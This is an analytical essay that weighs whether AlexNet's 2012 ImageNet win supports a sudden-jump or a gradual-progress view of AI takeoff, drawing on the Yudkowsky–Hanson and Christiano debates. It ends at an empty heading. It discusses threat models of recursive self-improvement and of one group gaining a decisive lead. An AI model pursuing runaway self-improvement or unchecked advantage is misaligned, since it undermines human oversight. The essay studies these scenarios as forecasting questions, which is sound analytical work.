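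The evidence on whether AI systems can share learned knowledge is less one-sided than 1a3orn's verdict suggests. Researchers routinely adapt networks trained on ImageNet to other images, and they have connected language models to vision models without great difficulty. But commenters noted that developers still train most large models from scratch. Averaging the weights of two networks can combine what they have learned, but generally only if they had the same starting point and shared the early part of their training. Two language models from different companies cannot simply swap what they have learned, although one can train on text the other generated. Hanson was right about what people can do with trained networks, while Yudkowsky was partly right about separately trained systems.

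Yudkowsky expected AI self-improvement to begin only above a level of capability that AlexNet had not reached. The faster progress after 2012 came from people, money and hardware.

Hanson had tried to find an earlier test. He reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, writing and science should have caused the great accelerations in human history, and he thought they had not. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky answered, "It hadn't occurred to me to try to derive that kind of testable prediction." He thought population and output were poor measures of how fast designs improve. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better might leave fewer wolves alive, because there are only so many rabbits. That is a reasonable point about measurement, but it leaves his theory with few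 consequences that anyone could have checked before a self-improving AI existed.

### Two verdicts on the same years

In September 2021 Yudkowsky told Christiano that events from 2015 to 2020 had fallen "to a much more Eliezerish side than Eliezer" on the spectrum between his own views and Hanson's. He counted this as his own mistake, because he had not gone far enough in that direction. He had in mind systems such as GPT-3, a language model with a fairly simple design that could do many tasks without separate training for each. Christiano thought that predictions based on Yudkowsky's views were "much more wrong than right" for the same period.

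Yudkowsky was mostly judging how general and how simple the successful systems were. By those criteria, deep learning looks closer to his side than to Hanson's, though it is not clear that he predicted it. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a part of the brain for car design, so a general architecture must be able to cover many fields. 1a3orn searched the text of the debate for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The nearest passage is a claim that no AI could match people at a job like biological research without being able to learn many other jobs. That is a prediction about breadth, which even a very complicated design could satisfy.

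Christiano asked whether AI had improved in jumps. He thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how far the game-playing program AlphaZero had departed from the earlier trend, and he expected AI to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks. On ImageNet, programs took about three years to cross that range, rather than hours or weeks.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to settle the matter with a bet but had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that someone with such unspecific expectations cannot later claim that events proved him right. Much of the 2008 debate has the same problem. If people still disagree about whose prediction was right after seeing the evidence, the predictions were probably too vague to be worth much.

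Yudkowsky's better record on general methods does not show that he was right about sudden progress, because general methods can improve smoothly and specialised ones can improve suddenly. Christiano pointed out that language models, which are general, get steadily better as developers make them larger. One of Yudkowsky's own favourite examples of a shock is AlphaFold 2, a specialised program that DeepMind released in 2020 and that only predicts the shapes of proteins. AlexNet's victory over hand-designed features shows that learning from data worked better than building in expert knowledge, but a gradual victory, with neural networks overtaking the older methods by half a point a year, would have shown the same thing.

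## How good is the case that 2012 supports the sudden-jump view?

People who expect a sudden jump rarely cite AlexNet. In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano asked them for the historical examples they found most convincing. Yudkowsky answered in September 2021, in a running commentary on the essay, and did not name AlexNet. His examples in the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) were humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, AlphaGo (the DeepMind program that beat a top Go player in 2016), the Wright brothers, AlphaFold 2 and the Transformer.

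AlphaGo is this side's usual example from AI, and Issawiki has a page called *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mentions AlphaGo and language models as cases where progress looked jumpy. Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) dates the start of deep learning to 2006, when Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a way to prepare multi-layer networks for training.

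Two writers come closer to using 2012 as evidence for a sudden jump. Gwern calls the revival of neural networks sudden and attributes it to a hardware overhang that grew until deep learning was "doomed to success". But this explanation of a past surprise doesn't predict another one. A commenter on the 2021 debate used the start of deep learning as a model for how a new technique could upset forecasts, but that argument is more about the rate of progress than about a jump. Anyone who wants a fuller case from AlexNet has to assemble it from Yudkowsky's general claims about technology.

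AlexNet may be missing from Yudkowsky's list because it did very little that no earlier program had done. No aeroplane had really flown before the Wright brothers' did, and no single bomb could destroy a city before the atomic bomb, but other programs were already labelling photographs when AlexNet did it better. Yudkowsky contrasts his examples with a stable manufacturing industry, in which many small innovations add up to a 10% better benchmark score each year. AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up on a benchmark, which puts it somewhere between his examples and that kind of steady progress.

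### From parts to effects

Yudkowsky disputes Christiano's inference that a slightly worse AI, built a little earlier, will change the world almost as much as an incredibly powerful one. He accepts that somebody will build the slightly worse AI, but he doesn't think this tells us much about its effects, because it could contain 19 of the 20 critical insights without having 95% of the later system's ability. He says AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. He also asks which earlier cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

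Applied to AlexNet, the argument has three steps:

1. Nearly all of AlexNet's parts existed before 2012.
2. Earlier systems with most of those parts did not have a matching share of AlexNet's effect.
3. So smooth progress in a technology's parts does not guarantee smooth progress in its effects.

The first step of the argument is true. Convolutional networks and backpropagation were decades old, researchers had been training networks on GPUs for at least six years, and ImageNet had been available since 2009. Dropout was the main new technique. Gwern goes further and argues that neural network researchers had always had enough ideas and lacked only results.

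A list of parts leaves out their size, though. AlexNet had a thousand times as many parameters as LeCun's 1998 network and used far more arithmetic. So although almost none of its ideas were new in 2012, the inputs had changed a lot since the 1990s.

The second step depends on what "effect" means. If it means accuracy, versions of AlexNet with something missing did nearly as well as the full system. A single network's error was only about two points higher than that of the winning entry, which averaged several networks. Berkeley's incomplete copy would still have beaten Tokyo by seven points. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a network on one graphics card with half as many feature detectors in each convolutional layer, and its error was only 1.2 points higher than the full-size network's. Christiano would expect this pattern, in which a slightly worse machine is slightly less useful.

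If "effect" means influence on other researchers, the second step looks much stronger. Earlier GPU-trained networks had won a road-sign recognition contest without changing what most ImageNet teams did, but a year after AlexNet nearly every ImageNet team used neural networks. Nothing before AlexNet had produced even a tenth of that change among ImageNet teams.

Earlier networks did have an effect outside computer vision. Speech laboratories were already switching to neural networks before AlexNet won, so the second step is false as a claim about deep learning as a whole. Yudkowsky's side can reply that success in one field did little to help people forecast another. Computer vision researchers could have read about the speech results, but most of them kept designing features by hand. I think this reply works for the people in the field, but it implies that their surprise was partly due to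 what they were paying attention to.

*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, an online discussion of the chimpanzee argument, illustrates how this can happen with the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity better. The physicist learns algebra much faster than a beginner would, so their ability in algebra jumps sharply even though their ability in physics does not. Researchers had similarly applied neural networks to digits, road signs and speech for years before a team entered them in the ImageNet contest, so part of the jump came from the networks' late start on photographs.

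The third step follows if we accept the second, but it shows only that smooth effects are not guaranteed. One counterexample is enough to show that, and Christiano, who gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, never said they were guaranteed. To show that we should expect a jump, and not only that one is possible, proponents of the sudden-jump view need either evidence that such jumps are common or a reason why AI in particular should produce one.

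### Do first versions usually matter?

In a follow-up discussion a few days later, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues considered how common such jumps are. Ajeya Cotra, then a forecaster at Open Philanthropy, summarised Christiano's view that new things first appear as poor, small-scale prototypes and have large effects only after a lot of investment and research. AlexNet fits this view well. In October 2012 it mislabelled about one photograph in six and had no customers, and the products came years later.

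Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked what could make this a general law. The power of the first atomic bomb depended on the physics of nuclear chain reactions, not on what people find impressive. If AI goes from being unable to do human-level science to being able to within a year, Bensinger thinks we should estimate the effects from what human scientists can do, and spend little time on what the first steam engine or telescope did. He said that looking at the record of all technologies is like standing in a bookshop and worrying that it may not have your book because most shops don't sell books.

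Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, preferred to start from the record of past technologies. If one in 20 had a huge immediate effect, he would give AI about a 5% chance of having one and change that estimate only for a specific reason. Nuclear weapons offered such a reason because they used entirely new physics. Shah saw no equivalent for AI, and did not see why the human brain should be a different kind of thing from a convolutional network. Bensinger replied that he was thinking of a known example, humans, who can do particle physics although their ancestors never needed to, and not of some mysterious new principle.

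On Shah's view, AlexNet is a relevant precedent because it was a convolutional network, but its measured jump amounted to only a few years of progress. On Bensinger's view, the arrival of general intelligence is what matters, and a program that can only label photographs is little evidence about that. So the people with the strongest case for expecting a jump have the least reason to cite 2012 in support of it.

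### Thresholds

Yudkowsky also argues that a small change can have a huge effect. He told Christiano that some part of any process will look continuous, but that the world can still change abruptly. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which was already very close to a self-sustaining reaction an hour before it reached one. Another is the attacks of 11 September 2001. No attack a tenth as large, with a tenth of the news coverage, had prepared people for them a year earlier.

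In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, so a million neutrons become a million times *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, about 45 neutrons are left if *k* is 0.999, compared with about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. Adding a little more uranium moves *k* smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001, and nothing special happens inside the uranium when *k* passes one.

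*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* argues that intelligence has at least one threshold of this kind. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and grew gradually to three or four times the size, yet the two species differ enormously in what they can do. Nobody knows which change mattered, so nobody can tell how close today's AI is to a similar point. The supplement compares waiting for clear signs to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon, which would be millions of years later but only two days before they arrive.

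AlexNet resembles the chimpanzee case in that it was a larger and slightly improved version of LeCun's design and did something the smaller version had not. But the number of parameters grew a thousandfold over 14 years, doubling about every 17 months, which is hardly a small change. The smaller network was also useful, since banks were using networks like it to read cheques in the 1990s. A threshold argument needs a small change in the input to produce a large change in the output, and AlexNet's accuracy shows no sign of such a threshold.

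People's response was closer to a threshold. A network with an error of 27% would have finished about third in 2012 and looked like one more entry. The actual network had an error of 16.4% and won by so much that nearly everyone switched to neural networks. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a slightly worse AI may exist earlier, but it won't be the one whose exciting result persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on a bigger version. Google's $44 million bid for three researchers with no product is a smaller, real example.

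AlexNet shifted research attention, but it gave the Toronto team no power over the world, and rivals overtook the team within 13 months. Yudkowsky can answer that he never expected early jumps in ability to change the world at once. He thinks AlphaFold 2 was a large jump that has had little practical effect so far, because people could already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delays were bureaucratic. He expects the same of other systems until one can get around such obstacles.

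This answer saves his general position but weakens the argument from AlexNet. If the effect that matters is ability, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend. If it is influence on researchers, the change was dramatic but very different from the one the sudden-jump view predicts. The argument is convincing only if we use influence to show that there was a jump and then ability to explain why it matters.

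#### Was there a feedback loop?

A nuclear chain reaction can run away because each generation of neutrons produces the next. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI systems become good enough to improve themselves, but this did not happen in 2012, because AlexNet could not help design its successors.

The best reply is that there was a feedback loop that ran through people. A good result attracted researchers and money, which led to better results, which attracted more of both. This probably helped keep progress fast after 2012. But the loop moved only as fast as hiring and budgets allowed, and it helped every laboratory that joined in. It also can't explain why training compute had already started growing faster around 2010.

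Even a real feedback loop need not cause a jump. AI Impacts notes that if each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, progress could become very fast, but that this would not strictly be a discontinuity. In Christiano's example, AI doubles the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again after six months, again after another three, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. All the doublings after the first would fit into a single year. In practice some physical limit would stop this, but until then every step would be continuous, and the early steps would be visible.

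Yudkowsky replies that the difference between a *k* of 0.999 and one of 1.001 refutes the idea that mediocre self-improvement gives years of warning. But how fast a reaction grows depends on the time between generations as well as on *k*. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, its output doubled about every two minutes, slowly enough for them to shut it down. A bomb goes through its generations in a tiny fraction of a second. We can't tell from the years after 2012 whether AI would resemble the reactor or the bomb, because AI was not yet contributing to AI research.

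### A change of slope

The commenter who used deep learning as a model made an argument that doesn't require a jump. The first version of a new technique might be only slightly better than existing methods, or even worse. If the technique then improves much faster than they did, powerful AI could arrive well before anyone who extended the old trend would expect. On this account, new ideas mostly change how fast progress happens, because turning an idea into a working system takes a lot of detailed work.

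The contest results support a shift to faster progress better than they support a jump, since most of the field's lead over its old trend by 2015 came from progress after AlexNet. If progress had returned to its old rate after AlexNet's result in 2012, the field would have taken about 17 years to reach the error rate that won in 2015, instead of three.

Yudkowsky uses the same period to attack forecasts that assume better methods steadily reduce the computing power a task needs. He calculates that if the compute needed halves every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have matched any AI system of 2021 when given about 50 times as much compute. He thinks this is plainly wrong, because in 2006 researchers had no standard way to turn a lot more compute into much better results. His example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The leading entry in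 2007 combined 107 separate models. A modern researcher would ask why the team didn't train one much larger model, but at the time larger neural networks helped little and deeper ones did not work.

Later measurements give him some support. By the same reasoning, a language model without the Transformer should have matched GPT-2, from 2019, with only about twice as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that an LSTM would need about 77 times as much. Their estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the steady discount to hold.

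Another commenter pointed out that many new ideas just keep an existing trend going. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law this way, as a series of separate techniques that each work for a while and then run out. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander counts only two changes of trend in the history of AI. The first was in the size of training runs, around 2010. The second was in the length of tasks that AI can complete, around 2024, when developers began letting models use more compute while answering. Alexander does not think the second was the kind of new paradigm that Yudkowsky had in mind, and he saw no sign of one by February 2026. Some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, still expect the decisive method to be one that nobody has found yet.

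Alexander examines Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put human-level AI in the 2050s and now looks about twenty years too late. She expected the effective compute behind leading models (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of methods) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If growth were constant, a trillionfold increase would take about 22 years at her rate and 12 at the actual rate. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's study of how much less computing power later networks needed to match AlexNet. Alexander thinks this misled her because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and methods improve faster on hard ones.

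So a forecast can miss by decades even without a new paradigm if its author misjudges the rate of progress. Yudkowsky deserves partial credit. He had argued that powerful AI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something better. Alexander thinks deep learning did pay off quickly, which required no new technique.

A change of slope also fits Christiano's view. He told Yudkowsky to expect "a somewhat rapid change in derivative" when AI's output overtakes that of people, because total output then follows the faster-growing part. He also expects a new technique to start out worse than the old one and attract attention before overtaking it, so observers can compare the two curves. The two sides disagree about how much time that would leave. If the rate of progress rises almost sixfold, as it did on ImageNet, an event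 that the old trend puts 20 years away arrives in under four. Someone who checks the trend every year would have time to notice the change, but a government that needs five years to pass and enforce a law would be too late.

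## How good is the case that 2012 supports the gradual-progress view?

Hanson's case for gradual progress is mainly about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. In a March 2018 blog post, Hanson agrees that change will be rapid once AI can replace most workers, but expects it to happen all over the world rather than inside one dominant system. If AI progress were unusually lumpy, with most of it coming from a few large advances, a team that found one could leave everyone else behind. But according to research on innovation, most of the value usually comes from many small improvements, and Hanson thinks computer science has followed the same pattern so far.

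In a 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson said that the best locomotives since about 1800 had improved somewhat unevenly, but that even the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. He expects the same of AI because he believes intelligence consists of a great many tools, most of them useful for only a few jobs. Even a big improvement to one of them would usually add little to the whole, so no single discovery should transform intelligence.

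A commenter on Hanson's post raised an objection like Yudkowsky's to Christiano, arguing that many small advances led to the first nuclear bomb but none produced an explosion until they were combined.

Hanson also used lumpiness to judge how soon human-level AI might come. Suppose the expected wait is 200 years. If human-level AI needs one discovery that could happen in any year, it has about a 5% chance of arriving within ten years. If it needs 100 equal steps that come at random but at a steady average rate, it will probably arrive within about 20 years of the expected date, and its chance of arriving in the next ten years is practically zero. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long given how much AI has improved since.

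The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption of a steady rate, which did not hold on ImageNet after 2011.

### Do citations reveal unusually large advances?

In a podcast, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson proposed a test based on citations. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson expected to find nothing unusual.

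The test needs a correction because some fields cite much more than others. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. An aerospace engineering paper with 20 citations, where the average was 5.65, scores 3.5, which is higher than the 2.6 for a developmental biology paper with 100 citations, where the average was 38.67. After this correction, the 14 fields in the study had nearly the same distribution of scores.

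On the curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted, the top 10% of papers receive about 44% of all citations, and the top 1% receive about 12%. The other 90% receive only about 56%, which is still the majority that Hanson's argument requires. The study also provides very little evidence about modern AI, since its only computing field was cybernetics, with 704 journal articles from 1999.

Fields are less alike than Hanson assumed. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) examined 184 fields. If all fields had the same citation distribution, about 10% of the papers in each would score above 2.36. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, whereas chance alone would have produced about 13 such fields. It ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood.

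This variation is partly useful, because the test could not detect an unusually lumpy field if citation patterns were the same in every field. But much of the variation came from uncited papers. When Waltman and colleagues left those out, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, against about 14 expected by chance. They also found that fields differed much more when they counted three years of citations instead of ten. Hanson wanted to allow for the possibility that machine learning had become lumpy only in the last five years, but the newest papers in such a test would have too few years of citations to give reliable results.

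*Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, describes a second correction that makes nearly all fields look alike. The correction divides a paper's citations by one number and raises the result to a power, with both numbers chosen to fit the field. Raising scores to a power changes how spread out they are, so this correction would remove the differences that Hanson's test is meant to find.

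#### Size or rank?

A day or so after writing the post, Hanson added the caveat that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the best paper in every field gets 1,000 citations, the second best 500, the third 333, and so on. A field whose best advance is twice as important as its tenth best would then have the same citation curve as one where the best is a thousand times as important. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way and wanted clear evidence before accepting it.

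Some evidence suggests that citations reflect how research is organised. In *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, Golosovsky (2020) compared physics, mathematics and economics papers from 1984, using their citations to estimate their underlying appeal to readers. The spread of this appeal was nearly the same in all three subjects. Golosovsky thinks this is probably because research teams and institutions have a similar hierarchy everywhere. If so, the similar spread reveals very little about the sizes of discoveries.

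Golosovsky also found that the curves of different fields diverge among highly cited papers many years after publication. A paper like AlexNet's would be in this part of the curve, so the curves are least similar where Hanson's argument most depends on their similarity.

Hanson suggested in a later addition to the post that patents might be a better measure, because they have market values as well as citations. Golosovsky notes that citations to American patents have about the same spread as citations to papers. But that figure covers all patents, and Hanson wanted to know whether AI patents differ from the rest.

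#### Later measurements

More recent studies give some idea of what the test's result would be. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few papers get nearly all of them. Radicchi and colleagues' curve has a Gini coefficient of about 0.58.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looked at 7.2 million computer science papers. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. If citations follow the same type of curve as in the 2008 study, the share going to the top 1% of papers rose from about 13% to about 19%. The citation data before 2012 are too limited to show whether AlexNet had a similar effect. Data on how much papers concentrate on the same keywords go back to 1990, and that concentration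 did not change in 2012.

Citations look even more concentrated at machine learning conferences. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, report Gini coefficients between 0.6 and 0.8 at seven AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, with no steady rise. At one of them, the International Conference on Learning Representations, papers had an average of 230 citations but a median of 35. The average is more than six times the median, compared with about twice on Radicchi and colleagues' curve. The ratios differ partly because Ma and colleagues combined papers from different years, and the older ones had more time to be cited.

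The pattern extends to papers that apply AI in other sciences. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that the most-cited fifth of these papers get about 80% of the group's citations, and that citations are spread less evenly among them than among other papers in the same discipline.

Together, these studies suggest that AI's citations are somewhat more concentrated than usual, which is not what Hanson expected, though none of them compares machine learning papers with other fields by the method he proposed. But citations could become more concentrated without any change in the size of advances. When a field grows quickly, newcomers may all cite the same few well-known papers. Companies also keep some of their most important work secret, so the largest advances may not produce a paper.

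### Measuring the advances directly

Hanson described a more direct test in his conversation with AI Impacts. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, vary the effort they put into each, and measure how much the architecture matters. If a better architecture improved results by 10%, it would be useful but would not change much overall. If it made a system 10 or 100 times better, one team could suddenly get far ahead, which Hanson said would be "a huge thing".

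The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on language models come close to this test. Most of the changes they tested individually cut the compute needed by less than half. The move from the older LSTM design to an early Transformer had a much larger effect. They estimate that at the scale of 2023 models, it made training 352 times as efficient. That is about 72% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

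This pattern is much lumpier than the one Hanson described, and 352 is well above the factor of 100 he mentioned. The figure is extrapolated from small models, but it would have to be more than 30 times too high for the true value to be below 10. But nobody suddenly gained a 352-fold advantage over their rivals, because the advantage grew only as developers used more compute, and the Google researchers who invented the Transformer published the design in 2017.

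So a large advance doesn't necessarily give its inventors a large lead, and AlexNet is another example. This supports Hanson's conclusion more than the argument for it. Hanson expected AI's gains to spread because no single advance would be very big, but in these two cases they spread because other people could copy a big advance.

### How much should a single event count?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, treated AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate, partly because it needed only three days of playing against itself and used one neural network where its predecessors used two. Hanson replied that one large event should barely change anyone's view of how large such events usually are. After a big earthquake, we don't conclude that earthquakes in general are bigger than we thought, because we already knew big ones happen occasionally. Two large advances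 in a row would be stronger evidence.

The same reasoning applies to AlexNet. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in 2010 an advance as large as AlexNet within a few years had a 70% chance under the sudden-jump view and a 50% chance under the gradual-progress view. After AlexNet, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should multiply the odds for the sudden-jump view by 70/50, or 1.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 58%.

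A second advance of the same kind would raise the probability to 66% and a third would raise it to 73%, if each were equally informative. Passing 90% would take seven such advances in total.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that something like AlexNet had a 50% chance under the gradual-progress view. If that chance had been only 5%, one such event would have raised the probability of the sudden-jump view to 93%. Hanson's earthquake comparison therefore defends only a version of the gradual view that included occasional large advances all along. Hanson's version does include them, but it is easy to decide after an event that one had always given it a 50% chance, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky stated such a probability before 2012.

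#### Separate advances or one?

Whether more breakthroughs followed AlexNet depends on how we count the Transformer and the large language models built with it. Lu and colleagues count them as two. They classed a noun as a new idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. They found that the share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet, declined, and rose sharply again after the Transformer.

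But two waves of new vocabulary can have the same cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on the essay that much of what Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo Zero was also true of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They too used a simple design and a lot of computing power, and they beat more specialised systems. AlexNet had beaten systems that relied on hand-designed features in the same way. Its success gave people a good reason to try the approach on other problems, so later successes were less surprising on either view.

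If another large success then had an 80% chance under the gradual-progress view and an 85% chance under the sudden-jump view, observing it would raise the probability of the sudden-jump view only from 58% to 60%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how little we learn from an event that both sides expect.

Counting everything as one advance creates a problem for the gradual view, because it leaves fewer lumps but makes the remaining one much larger. AlexNet's lead over the old ImageNet trend grows from about four years to about 18 if we also credit it with the progress it made possible by 2015. To keep the lumps small, people who hold the gradual view have to treat the later advances as substantial discoveries in their own right, which then count as additional evidence.

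### What Shulman and Christiano said about the record

In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman read the record as showing that progress in AI software is "not drastically jumpy". According to the transcript, this view had led him to bet that AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He based the bet largely on the earlier trend in Go programs and DeepMind's much higher spending. One successful bet is limited evidence, but it shows that someone who expected continuity could foresee an event that others remember as a shock.

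The Transformer is the hardest case for Shulman's reading. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the Transformer made training about seven times as efficient, which equals nearly two years of progress in methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 77 at the scale of 2017 models, which equals a little under five years by the same calculation. Both figures are below the ten years of progress in one year that Shulman would have called a drastic jump.

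However, the rate of progress in this calculation includes the Transformer's own contribution, which makes the Transformer look less exceptional. If we remove that contribution from the larger estimate, the remaining methods improved about 286-fold in 11 years. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals more than eight years of progress. So the answer ranges from two to eight years, and the upper end is close to Shulman's limit.

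Shulman said he would change his mind if one group's discovery produced a huge kink in results on programming or mathematics, with a much bigger impact than the jumps from ideas like the Transformer. AI has since become very good at both subjects, and OpenAI's o1 is probably the best candidate for such a discovery. But o1 also used more compute per answer, and DeepSeek roughly matched it within months, so it falls some way short of Shulman's condition.

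Ajeya Cotra suggested in the same discussion that forecasts based on past software progress already allow for future advances like the Transformer, because the past trend includes similar advances. This argument assumes that such advances will keep arriving at about the same rate. It is weaker if one of them accounts for most of the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, because that rate can't be estimated from a single case.

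In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano made the related claim that past AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights. He thought when a technology did need one, people had usually discovered it long before, or had started with a weak version and improved it over many years. AlexNet fits this description closely, since its main ideas were decades old.

AlexNet could not have worked without those old insights, but they did not determine when the breakthrough came. This makes it less likely that a secret idea will suddenly give one group an overwhelming advantage. A jump is still possible, because an old idea can have little effect for decades until somebody combines it with cheap hardware.

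### What would have counted against the gradual view?

AlexNet cut the best error rate by more than a third in one year, and people who believe in gradual progress say this is roughly what they would expect. If their view is compatible with a drop that large, it may be compatible with any result. Hanson's reply that the drop looks less unusual after allowing for hardware adds to this worry, because some adjustment can make almost any jump look smaller.

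The view does exclude some things, however. We can imagine versions of 2012 that would have been hard to reconcile with it.

| What happened | What would have been hard to explain |
|---|---|
| AlexNet's error was 16.4%, about four years ahead of the trend | An error below 10%, more than ten years ahead |
| Similar networks had already won smaller contests | No earlier network had done well at anything |
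| A network with half as many feature detectors did almost as well | Removing any one part brought the error back to about 26% |
| Nine teams beat AlexNet's result within 13 months | Rivals who had read the paper were still behind years later |

The first row is the least convincing test because AI Impacts chose its ten-year threshold after 2012, and nobody on the gradual side had named one beforehand. The second and third rows are better tests because they do not depend on a threshold. If AlexNet had appeared without precursors, or had worked only with every part in place, it would have looked much more like the first nuclear bomb.

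The last row is the best test, because in 2013 the result could easily have been different. If the Toronto team had used Google's computers to win every contest for the next five years, people would now cite 2012 as proof that one discovery can give one group a lasting lead. Hanson had argued since 2008 that useful knowledge leaks too quickly for that.

How much this counts against the sudden-jump view depends on how likely it was under that view. Suppose rivals had only a 30% chance of catching up within 13 months if the sudden-jump view was right, and an 80% chance if the gradual view was right. If the two views started out equally likely, the gradual view's probability would rise to 73%, and this increase would outweigh the small shift the other way from AlexNet's size. But Yudkowsky expected a lasting lead only from an AI that could improve itself. If he would also have given rivals an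 80% chance of catching up with an image-recognition program, their success favours neither view.

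## Would a breakthrough like 2012 look the same in a heavily funded field?

Christiano expects smaller jumps in future mainly because, as he said in his September 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, "it's easier to improve things that people haven't spent much money on". When few people work on a problem, many simple improvements are still available, and whoever finds a few of them gets a long way ahead. Once thousands of people have worked on it, the simple improvements have already been made, and the rest come in small steps that average out to a smooth trend.

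To apply this to advanced AI, Christiano needs a further prediction, which he made separately. He expects that well before the relevant technology can transform the world, people will spend so much on it that the only limit will be the number of skilled workers. He estimated spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year in 2021 and guessed that it would reach trillions.

The principle fits 2012 well, since only one of the six teams in the labelling contest used a deep network. A week later, in a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano called AlexNet the leading example of a deep learning prototype and said it changed people's opinions very quickly. He thought later innovations had surprised people less, and that developers could increasingly get the same benefit by making a model modestly larger.

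Progress in Go jumped further than progress on ImageNet did. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year in Elo, a rating based on the results of games. DeepMind's best successor to AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in roughly five. Christiano made some allowance for faster hardware and for the inflated ratings that result when versions of one program play each other. He first estimated a lead of five or six years, then settled on about ten. He explains this jump in a similar way to the one on ImageNet, saying that individual programmers had been setting the records until a large laboratory took over, which is very unlikely to happen twice for the same problem.

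### How a rich field can miss something

Yudkowsky replies that total spending on a field is a poor guide to spending on the part that turns out to matter. People were investing heavily in travel when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but hardly anyone was trying to build those particular things. Advances often happen, he wrote, "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Even if a trillion dollars went into AI, the decisive prototype could still come from a project outside the main areas of investment. He takes Christiano's forecast to imply that nobody will spend $1 billion on the right path before somebody else has spent $100 million on it, and he sees no reason why that must be so.

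The principle also depends on where we draw the boundary of a field. One critic points to start-ups, which sometimes succeed where large companies with every incentive to do the same thing have failed. A defender can answer that the start-up was working in a neglected area, but if we call an area neglected only after somebody succeeds there, nothing could count against the principle. The same ambiguity affects the 2012 breakthrough. AlexNet was a product of neglect if its field was the use of neural networks to label photographs, which hardly anyone was working on, but not if its field was computer vision, which was established and had many researchers.

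Real cases can be hard to classify even with hindsight. A reader of the discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky preferred DeepL's translations to Google's and offered the small company as proof that a clever team can beat a rich one. But the comparisons the reader found gave conflicting results, and another reader doubted that Google had much reason to improve its service.

In a later discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra proposed, as a clearer test, looking only at measures that many people are trying hard to improve. In 1903 the cost of travelling a mile was such a measure, and the Wright brothers had no effect on it for years. They made a jump in the height a machine could fly, which few people were trying to improve. ImageNet error falls in between, because all the entrants were trying to lower it but there were very few of them.

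Bensinger objected that smooth progress in building ships and bridges has no bearing on whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can reason like a human scientist without much computing power. Shulman answered that the historical record, which includes computer science, shows how rarely a technology's value is concentrated in one discovery. He expects AI to speed up AI research enormously in any case, and said that a secret algorithm turning up at exactly the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle". He conceded that milestones are more likely to be reached when progress is unusually easy, and gave AlexNet and the move to GPUs as an example.

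#### Would the money arrive in time?

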